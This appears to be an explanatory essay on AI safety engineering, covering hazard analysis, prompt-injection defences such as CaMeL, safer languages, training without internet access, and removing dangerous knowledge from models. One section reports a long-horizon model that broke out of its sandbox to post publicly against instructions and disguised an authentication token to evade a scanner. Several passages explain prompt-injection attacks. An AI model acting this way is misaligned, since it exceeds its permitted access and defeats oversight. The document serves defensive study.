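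Researchers can also test forecasts about an intermediate step towards the harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Of those with internet access and language models from summer 2025, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with internet access alone. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecasts from 77 superforecasters and experts had been 27% and 12%, respectively. Most of these forecasters later learned the results, and their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

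Participants in the 2025 study expected AI to do well on the virology test much later than it did, while the trial's forecasters expected AI to help novices more than it did. Raising or lowering every estimate wouldn't correct both errors. Good test results may have been a weaker sign of practical help than people assumed, at least for the models of that time. When Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median outbreak forecast rose to 0.7%.

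### Deriving requirements from the harm

Engineers can also begin with the harm and work out what the system must never do, without estimating probabilities. One method for this is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook*. They developed it partly because accidents can happen when every component works as intended. In one of their examples, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device disabled cars that were being carried on ferries, and the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

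The handbook also illustrates the limits of failure rates. The manufacturer of an aircraft battery calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's smoke-removal system. Even a correct failure rate for the battery would not have revealed that problem.

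An STPA analysis starts with the losses that people want to avoid, such as a leak of sensitive information, and then identifies the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas use "hazard" more narrowly than this discussion has so far, to mean a state that the system should never be in. For an email assistant, the hazard is that it sends private text to somebody the user has not authorised. Access to private mail and a way to send it are not hazards in this sense, because the assistant normally has both. Inverting the hazard gives the first constraint, that the assistant must not send private text to anyone the user has not authorised.

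Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage, because the analyst might overlook a better one. In the email case, the analyst could still choose to remove the send function, which would satisfy the constraint for outgoing email and make much of the remaining analysis unnecessary.

If the developer keeps the function, they next draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The user controls the assistant by giving it instructions and approving drafts, and receives drafts and answers from it. The assistant controls the mailbox by searching, sending and forwarding, and receives the contents of the mail. In this diagram, prompt injection is text that arrives as information from the mailbox but works as an instruction from the user.

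The analyst then looks for *unsafe control actions*. In Rismani, Dobbe and Moon's *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI, a complete description of one has five parts: who or what acts, the action, whether the problem lies in taking, omitting or mistiming it, the circumstances, and the hazard that follows. For the email assistant, the analysis might produce these:

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Design constraint |
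|---|---|---|
| Taking an action | The assistant sends private text because a stranger's message asked for it | Only the user's own instructions can start a send |
| Omitting an action | The user fails to reject a draft with private text in it | The approval screen shows the full text and every recipient |
| Acting too early | The assistant sends a message before the automated check has finished | The mail software holds each message until the check ends |
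| Continuing too long | The assistant reads mail after the user has withdrawn permission | The mail service itself cuts off access |

The last row matches the OECD's report that the Instinct assistant kept accessing inboxes after it had lost permission.

Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer shut off the engines while it was still in the air. Vibration in the legs as they deployed had produced a false touchdown signal, so the computer's model of the situation was wrong. The handbook describes the same failure in the Mars Polar Lander, whose engines stopped 40 metres above the surface. The landing software did what its designers specified, but they had not specified that it should ignore the false signal. An assistant that obeys a hostile message is similarly wrong about where its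 instructions come from, and adding a second copy of the same AI model wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws on Leveson's work to argue that AI developers should rely less on low probabilities and more on constraints of this kind. He points out that training can make an unsafe output less likely but can't guarantee that it won't occur. This is a good reason to place a constraint in ordinary software where possible. The mail software can hold every message until a check ends, but developers can only aim in training for a requirement such as "The model must recognise hostile text".

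Leveson and Thomas also object to probabilities because software doesn't fail at random, as a metal part might. This objection is weaker for language models, whose answers are usually partly random, a fact that Jones and colleagues use. It still applies to the messages a model receives, especially if an attacker writes them. But a developer with a hundred constraints and limited time has to decide which to satisfy first, and STPA alone doesn't provide the rates that would help.

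Most of the evidence that STPA works is about finding problems. The handbook reports that in many comparisons STPA found everything older methods found and more, at a lower cost, although the method's developers wrote the handbook. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump and image generators. They concluded that its main steps carry over to AI, with adaptations for opaque models and complex outputs. Finding more hazards is useful, but it doesn't establish that the redesigned system will cause less harm.

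### Known and unknown scenarios

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. According to Dobbe, American investigators found that the system could not identify a crossing lorry and that Tesla had not designed it to. The crash could therefore happen even with every sensor working. Dobbe infers that the manufacturer should either make such scenarios detectable or confine the vision system to places where its errors can't create a hazard.

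ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles (ISO, 2022), covers hazards of this kind, which arise from an inadequate specification or poor performance rather than a broken part. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A lorry crossing in bright light is now a known hazardous scenario. Others remain unknown until somebody finds them in a test or on the road.

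*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) states that developers have to change what the vehicle does until the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable. They can improve a component or restrict a function, for example by disabling automated driving on roads with crossings. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a process in which developers can record a reasonable risk as acceptable and have to make a change only if the risk is unacceptable. The standard therefore permits a good deal of mitigation where the hierarchy of controls ranks elimination first.

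Developers can't redesign a vehicle around a scenario they haven't thought of, so the standard relies on testing for unknown scenarios. When a test exposes a hazardous scenario, the scenario becomes known and the developer has to consider a change. The developer also has to argue that the remaining unknown scenarios are rare enough. This is difficult because, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes, the standard provides no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are. The standard does suggest 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. It also requires developers to keep monitoring vehicles in use, which can lead to further changes and sometimes to recalls.

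An AI developer could sort an assistant's tasks in the same way. Unknown scenarios are probably a bigger problem for an assistant than for a car, because attackers write messages to exploit a model's weaknesses, whereas roads don't change in response to weaknesses in a car's vision. A new version of the model can also make a harmless scenario hazardous, even if the assistant's surroundings stay the same.

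### Failures that the tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the company's existing tests had not caught. Anthropic's pre-release tests also missed failures in 2026.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A sandbox, a software barrier around the model, should have stopped it, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and got through. Earlier models had given up on submitting the results.

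In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner had no complete token to detect. A check on each separate action could easily miss the purpose of the whole sequence.

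An analyst could have described the first failure in advance. "The model posts to an outside site when the user has restricted it to Slack" is an ordinary unsafe control action, and its cause resembles prompt injection, since text the model found during the task overrode the user's instruction. The analyst would have found it harder to predict that this model would spend an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox. Giving earlier models the same opportunity in a test would have suggested that the sandbox was adequate.

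OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to write new tests. It found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long tasks, which was one cause of the failures, and trained the new model to retain them better. The monitor it added, which reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, is only a safeguard. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. In the terms of ISO 21448, unknown hazardous scenarios had become known, and the company responded with functional changes.

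OpenAI tested the monitoring by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and rerunning them with the new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no figures. It also acknowledges that the model might not attempt the same action on every run, so a run without misbehavior could be due to chance. The company then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The reruns are encouraging evidence that the monitor catches the kinds of failure that led OpenAI to build it, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a failure nobody has seen yet.

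## Removing access through architecture and permissions

A monitor has to recognise each bad action, including kinds that nobody has seen. Developers can avoid relying on recognition by removing the path through which a model's behaviour would cause harm, without changing the model itself. A crude way to do this is to remove an email assistant's send function. Security researchers have looked for narrower restrictions that still let the assistant send email but prevent a stranger's message from making it do so.

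### Instructions inside data

In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in something it reads, such as a stranger's email, a web page or a calendar entry. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the text from the field to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

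When a language model reads a stranger's email for a user, it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of word fragments, and it computes its answer from all of them. It has no separate input for data. Developers can mark where the email begins and train the model to ignore instructions after the mark. But the mark is also text, and nothing in the model's structure stops the words after it from affecting what the model does.

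Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection. For more limited agents, they propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. A developer can meet this requirement without knowing how the model will react to any particular message, by restricting what the surrounding software lets the model do.

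### One email request, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies this principle in two ways. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models to protect the choice of actions, and labels data to control where it can go. Willison had proposed dividing the work this way in 2023.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Maria the total from the accountant's latest invoice.

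1. A *planner* model reads the request and a description of the available tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program:

```
mail  = latest_email(sender="accountant")
total = reader("What is the invoice total?", mail)
send_email(to="Maria", body=total)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it under the name `mail`. The planner never sees the contents. The interpreter labels them with their source and with the people who may read them.
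3. A second model, the *reader*, receives the email and returns the total. It has no tools. Because its answer derives from the email, the interpreter gives the answer the email's labels.
4. Before it sends anything, the interpreter compares the labels with a rule, for example that text from a private email may go only to people who are allowed to read that email. If Maria isn't one of them, the interpreter blocks the message.

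If the invoice contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the user's medical letters to a stranger, the model that reads it in an ordinary assistant can also send email. In CaMeL, the model that reads the invoice can only return text, even if the line completely misleads it. The program has no step that looks for medical letters, and the returned text can't add one.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee *control-flow integrity*, meaning that the system's actions stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still choose between branches that the plan already contains. If the user had asked the assistant to pay the invoice if it was overdue, an attacker could trigger the payment with an email saying that it was.

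The guarantee also doesn't cover the contents of the planned email. The reader might return €4,000 for a €400 invoice, and Maria would receive the wrong figure. If the user asks the assistant to send the total to "whoever the accountant names", the recipient comes from the untrusted email, and only the rules about data can stop the message from going to a stranger. CaMeL doesn't protect a user who pastes hostile text into the request either, because the planner treats the request as trusted.

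CaMeL therefore eliminates one hazard, which is that a stranger's text could add an action to the plan. The data rules are safeguards, because the interpreter has to apply them at every call, but they don't depend on a model recognising an attack.

Even the data rules have gaps. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking catches every forbidden flow, and give a counterexample. A program sets a variable called `rich` to true and changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret. An email that depends on the variable can then reveal that the user is rich. An attacker who controls only an incoming email can't make the planner write such a program, because the planner doesn't read the email, so the gap probably matters more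 for leaks that the planner creates by accident.

Garby and colleagues built a system with a machine-checked proof about information flow. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs on a set of banking tasks, presumably through routes that the rules allowed.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent and can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL to protect each of three agents: an orchestrator that took the user's request, an agent that read a database, and an agent that sent notifications. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

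The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs as they would have without the attack. But the orchestrator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner trusted the whole request, so it added an email to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data is vulnerable to some request that lets the data change an agent's plan. Their solution resembles the one for databases. Each agent has separate inputs for instructions and data. Its planner never reads the data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

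They tested this version on five models, with 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with the separate inputs. Two older models account for most of the improvement. For example, 36.1% of attacks on unprotected GPT-4.1 succeeded, compared with none on unprotected GPT-5.5.

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from the GPT-5.5 result that strong models no longer need the protection, since large tests with attackers who adapt to their target have found successful attacks on every frontier model tested. Zero successes in 949 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The stronger evidence for the new version is that an engineer can inspect the interpreter and see that a tool's output can't enter an instruction.

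### The cost in usefulness

A planner that can't read the email can't adjust its plan to what the email says. Some requests, such as "do what Maria asks in her message", can't be planned until something reads the message. Even for simpler requests, the planner has to write code for data it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues found they had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results.

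*AgentDojo* (2024) is a common test of how much a defence reduces a system's usefulness. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 70 tools that can return data containing attackers' instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that when CaMeL's released code was run on the full test, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, which may explain some of the difference.

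CaMeL seems to reduce task success less as models improve. On a different set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding the separate inputs for data lowered those two models' success by less than one further point.

But the researchers ran these tests with the data rules switched off. Garby and colleagues report that switching the rules on halves CaMeL's task success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without the rules, CaMeL protects the plan but leaves its contents open to manipulation, so a developer who also needs to control where private data goes should expect a larger drop in task success.

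AgentDojo may also be too easy. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on more dynamic tasks, and every defence that used GPT-4o completed far fewer of them than the undefended model did. Planning is harder still for an agent that operates a computer by clicking on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a complete plan before anything looked at the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

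Foerster and colleagues also show how an attacker can exploit the branches. Many plans include a step that closes a website's cookie notice. An advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can get the agent to click through to the attacker's site without adding anything to the plan. Data rules are little help here, because the same click might log the user in on one screen and delete a file on another.

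### Choosing what the agent can do without

Developers can get similar protection from simpler designs if they are willing to give up more. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six, including CaMeL's:

| Design | How it works | What hostile text in the data can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, as the model doesn't read it |
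| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the text of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles the output of a model without tools, but cannot read it | Corrupt that output |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Change the text of a planned email |
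| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The design targets hostile requests, so it adds little protection here |

An email assistant built as an action selector would be very safe but not very useful. It could open the user's inbox or start a blank message, but it couldn't summarise an email. Map-reduce suits a narrow job such as finding all of this month's invoices. A malicious file could still be misidentified as an invoice, but it couldn't be used to access the other files.

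Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit that developers can meet with different designs. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following in any one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The combination of all three creates the hazard in the email case. A developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients. Meta also permits sending after a person has checked the draft, though it acknowledges that people may approve warnings blindly.

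An assistant built on CaMeL breaks Meta's rule if the rule is read literally, because the system as a whole has all three properties. But neither of its models does. The planner can start actions but reads nothing untrusted, while the reader handles untrusted text but can't act. CaMeL thus applies much the same restriction inside the system, which lets it offer more functions than an assistant that gives up one of the three properties altogether.

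There is little public evidence of how widely companies had adopted such designs by 2026. Peters-Gill, Foerster, Garby and their colleagues all tested research prototypes on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) advised companies to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds, but this advice doesn't show what companies actually do.

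Claude's Gmail connection has had all three of Meta's properties since Anthropic added the send function. The rule allows all three under supervision, so the connection still complies when the default approval requests are on. In Auto mode, it complies only if the automated check counts as a reliable substitute for a person, which is doubtful because the check can miss risky actions.

### Android's memory-safety faults

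Engineers have measured the effect of removing a whole class of faults from ordinary software. Programs written in C and C++ can write past the end of the memory reserved for some data, or use memory they have already released. Attackers can sometimes exploit these *memory-safety* faults to run their own code. For decades, programmers looked for these faults one at a time or added protections that made them harder to exploit.

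Around 2019, Google's Android team began moving new development to languages that prevent most memory faults. One is Rust, whose compiler rejects code unless it can verify that the code uses memory safely. This is the same approach as writing an email program in a language that can't express a stranger's address. The team didn't have to predict where the next fault would appear, and it left most of the old code alone. In Android 13, according to Google (2022), about 21% of new code in C, C++ and Rust was in Rust.

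The figures below come from Google (2024) and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*.

| Year | Memory-safety faults as a share of Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2020 and 2021 | Above 70% |
| 2022 and 2023 | Below 70% |
| 2024 | 24% (by September) |
| 2025 | Below 20% |

The old code became safer because people kept finding and fixing its faults. If the average fault survives for $\lambda$ years, the fraction left after $t$ years is

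$$e^{-t/\lambda}$$

Google used $\lambda = 2.5$ in a simulation based on its own projects. At that value, five-year-old code retains $e^{-2} \approx 14\%$ of its faults. Most faults are therefore in recent code, so a team can prevent most future faults by changing only how it writes new code.

The number of memory-safety faults in Android fell along with their share, so the share did not fall only because other vulnerabilities became more common. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024. Google had projected 36 for 2024. If the counts and shares cover the same reports, Android had about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 (223 is 76% of 293) and, using Google's projection, about 114 in 2024 (36 is 24% of 150). Safer languages removed many of the memory-safety faults, but other kinds of vulnerabilities remained.

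Vander Stoep also compares Rust directly with C and C++. The team has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. At the historical rate for C and C++, about 1,000 per million lines, there would be about 5,000. People have had longer to find faults in the older code, but this could hardly explain such a large gap.

The one fault was in "unsafe" Rust, which lets programmers use operations that the compiler doesn't check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is unsafe, because an operating system sometimes has to control hardware directly. A separate safeguard in Android's memory allocator would have stopped attackers from exploiting the fault, so the safeguard was still useful after most of the hazard had gone.

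Android's engineers gave up very little by switching to Rust, because almost nothing they wanted to build depended on the memory faults it prevents. They rolled back medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes. CaMeL requires a larger sacrifice, because an assistant that can adapt its plan to what it reads is often more useful than one that can't.

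### Training without live internet access

OpenAI removed a much larger path, internet access during training, in October 2026. It had paused training of its most capable models in September after a security incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with this access barred, and that OpenAI announced the change on 23 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company cited the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems and internet security as its reasons.

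Developers can cut off internet access during training without predicting which website a model might interfere with, or why. This could hinder training if models needed the live internet to learn, but OpenAI says they don't need it for training or for "most evaluation". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of saved web pages in which agents can practise browsing.

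OpenAI had first tried a partial version. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it reduced the connections through which models might reach the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. It later tested these and found weaknesses in almost every one. Each remaining connection needed a working safeguard. The offline environment also depends on software barriers, so OpenAI still has to test and repair them. Even before the full ban, OpenAI said the higher security standards for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

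The ban covers training and most testing, and OpenAI plans to keep it until better safeguards justify wider access. The company can't extend it to every product, because an agent booking a train for tonight needs to see which trains are running. Removing access works when the harm depends on access that the product doesn't need. A model in training doesn't need the live internet, and many email assistants don't need to write to strangers. Removing access can't stop a medical chatbot from giving patients bad advice, because the bad advice reaches them the same way as the good advice.

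## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

When the answer itself would be harmful, a developer can try to remove the knowledge the model needs to give it. If developers foresee that a chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon, they usually train it to refuse such requests. Refusal acts as a safeguard, because the model still has the knowledge and has to refuse every time, however cleverly the person asks. A model that had never learned the relevant biology could not provide that help.

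Whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or merely doesn't show it matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies and anyone who has one can train it further. Researchers can test this by training the model on that subject and measuring how long it takes to catch up with an ordinary model. If it catches up almost immediately, it probably still had the knowledge, but if it needs about as much training as a model that was never trained on the subject, the knowledge was probably absent.

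Researchers have tried to make models that pass this test by filtering the training text, by *unlearning* (adjusting a trained model so that it loses its knowledge of a subject), and by confining that knowledge to a part of the network that they can delete.

### Filtering the training text

In filtering, a developer uses a program to find and remove training documents about the unwanted subject, then trains a model from scratch on the rest. The method relies on Drexler's point that a network can't reproduce information it never received and can't infer.

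In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest public tests of filtering. To avoid handling dangerous material, they measured the models' knowledge with public multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in. The questions covered subjects related to biological weapons, such as techniques for working with viruses.

The filter had two stages. A language model first extracted specialised terms from thousands of research papers on the subject, and a program searched every training document for them. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase contained too few of the terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then checked the others and returned the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

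The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). For some models, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two or more of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase. The last column of the table shows the average score on four tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

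| Training text | Stand-in questions, options shown | Stand-in questions, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Filtered by terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Filtered by terms, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, so that the models couldn't compare them, the filtered models did no better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. They scored about ten points above chance when the options were shown. Some of this may be exam technique, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. The researchers had dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler hints may remain, so the scores with hidden options are probably the better evidence. Filtering barely changed the models' general ability.

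The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after training withstood. Training on unrelated text quickly undid one of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. A company that adapts a model to its own documents might therefore remove such a safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of the original training, isn't much in absolute terms. They suspect that good text on the subject would be harder to obtain than computing power. Creating the stand-in papers and questions had cost over $200,000.

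Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary a question was based on. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, did stop models from using information in the prompt, so the two methods complement each other. No combination that the researchers tried resisted every attack.

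Anthropic's researchers got a weaker effect from a similar experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. The filter therefore removed a third of the measurable knowledge,

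$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

and left the other two thirds. They found no significant loss on harmless tests. O'Brien and colleagues had deliberately erred on the side of removing too much, which may explain part of the difference.

Removing whole documents is crude, because an otherwise harmless article can contain two dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers replaced each one with a placeholder. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/30 of the computation. Both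 methods became more effective as the models grew, and token filtering made the model only slightly worse at biology.

Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, models with the medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered ones, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. This is evidence against the worry that an ignorant model might be worse at recognising what it should refuse. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily train them to treat two removed subjects differently.

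Developers filter their training text but publish little about it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model states that the company "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training", especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study that found one implementation of filtering ineffective on that model, and says that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. A company's statement that it filters its data is therefore weak evidence that it has filtered for a particular foreseen harm.

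### Unlearning and what it leaves behind

Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers would prefer to remove knowledge from the model they have. Unlearning takes a trained model, a set of examples of the unwanted subject and a set of examples of what the model should keep. An algorithm then adjusts the weights. In one simple version it minimises

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

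where $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the model's prediction error on the unwanted subject and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is its error on everything else. The minus sign rewards errors on the unwanted subject. If all goes well, the resulting model does badly on that subject and about as well as before on the rest.

A model can perform badly on a subject and still retain knowledge of it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until their outputs matched almost perfectly and the two would have been very hard to tell apart with ordinary tests. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. Some of its knowledge of Korean must have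 remained in the weights even though it no longer affected the outputs.

The experiment counts against any method that corrects a model's outputs, because such a method can at best match a model that never saw the data. Rathi and Radford also tested an unlearning method that scrambles internal processing instead, and it did poorly too. At their largest size, the unlearned model regained its medical knowledge with one-thirteenth of the further training needed by the model trained with the medical tokens removed. Unlearning's disadvantage grew with model size.

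### Starting again from an unlearned model's outputs

Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. The new model later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. It had been trained only on that model's outputs, which contained no usable Korean.

One possible remedy is for a developer to make a model unlearn a subject and then train a fresh model to imitate its outputs, a process called distillation. The new model learns the abilities that the first one displays, but not those that unlearning has merely suppressed. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so they could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost.

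A fresh student otherwise needs a great deal of training. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. A higher $\alpha$ makes the removal more durable but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% as much computation. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a judgement about all of it.

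A developer who already has the model can repair it with 60–80% of the compute needed to retrain it. That figure appears to cover only the repair, so a developer who has not yet trained a model would also need the compute for the original training, bringing the total to 160–180% of a single training run. That developer would do better to filter the data from the start, if they can label it.

The results were also less impressive on a more realistic model, Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights. Weapons-related knowledge took longer to return, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and some rival methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A company with more computing power might well do better, but the researchers haven't shown this.

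### Confining knowledge to a removable part

In *gradient routing*, the developer decides during training where the network will store knowledge of a subject. Training repeatedly calculates a gradient, which indicates how each weight should change to reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) proposed multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text, usually 1 to let a change through and 0 to block it. The developer reserves some weights for the dangerous subject, labels the text, and lets text on that subject change only the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero to get a model without the knowledge, so one training run produces versions both with and without it.

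In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of gradient routing to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology changed only a small group of weights in each layer. For a sample of other articles, the researchers switched that group off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual.

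This method's main attraction is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it in full. With routing, the network soon comes to handle the subject in the reserved weights, so even unlabelled text on the subject mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well in Spanish as if it had been trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

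The Wikipedia model had less knowledge of biology than a model trained without any biology articles. It even had less than a model trained with a stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environment articles, but it kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. Bringing its biology knowledge back to normal took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the strictly filtered model and seven times as many as for an unlearned model. The Wikipedia model needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

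*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports greater damage from a similar attempt to confine passages that a model had memorised because they appeared repeatedly in its training text. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers removed anything, and removal did more damage the longer the model had trained. Repeated passages may be harder to isolate than biology, since they can be made of the same ordinary language as the rest of the training text. Still, the result shows that confining something to one part of a network doesn't guarantee that it can be removed without harming the rest.

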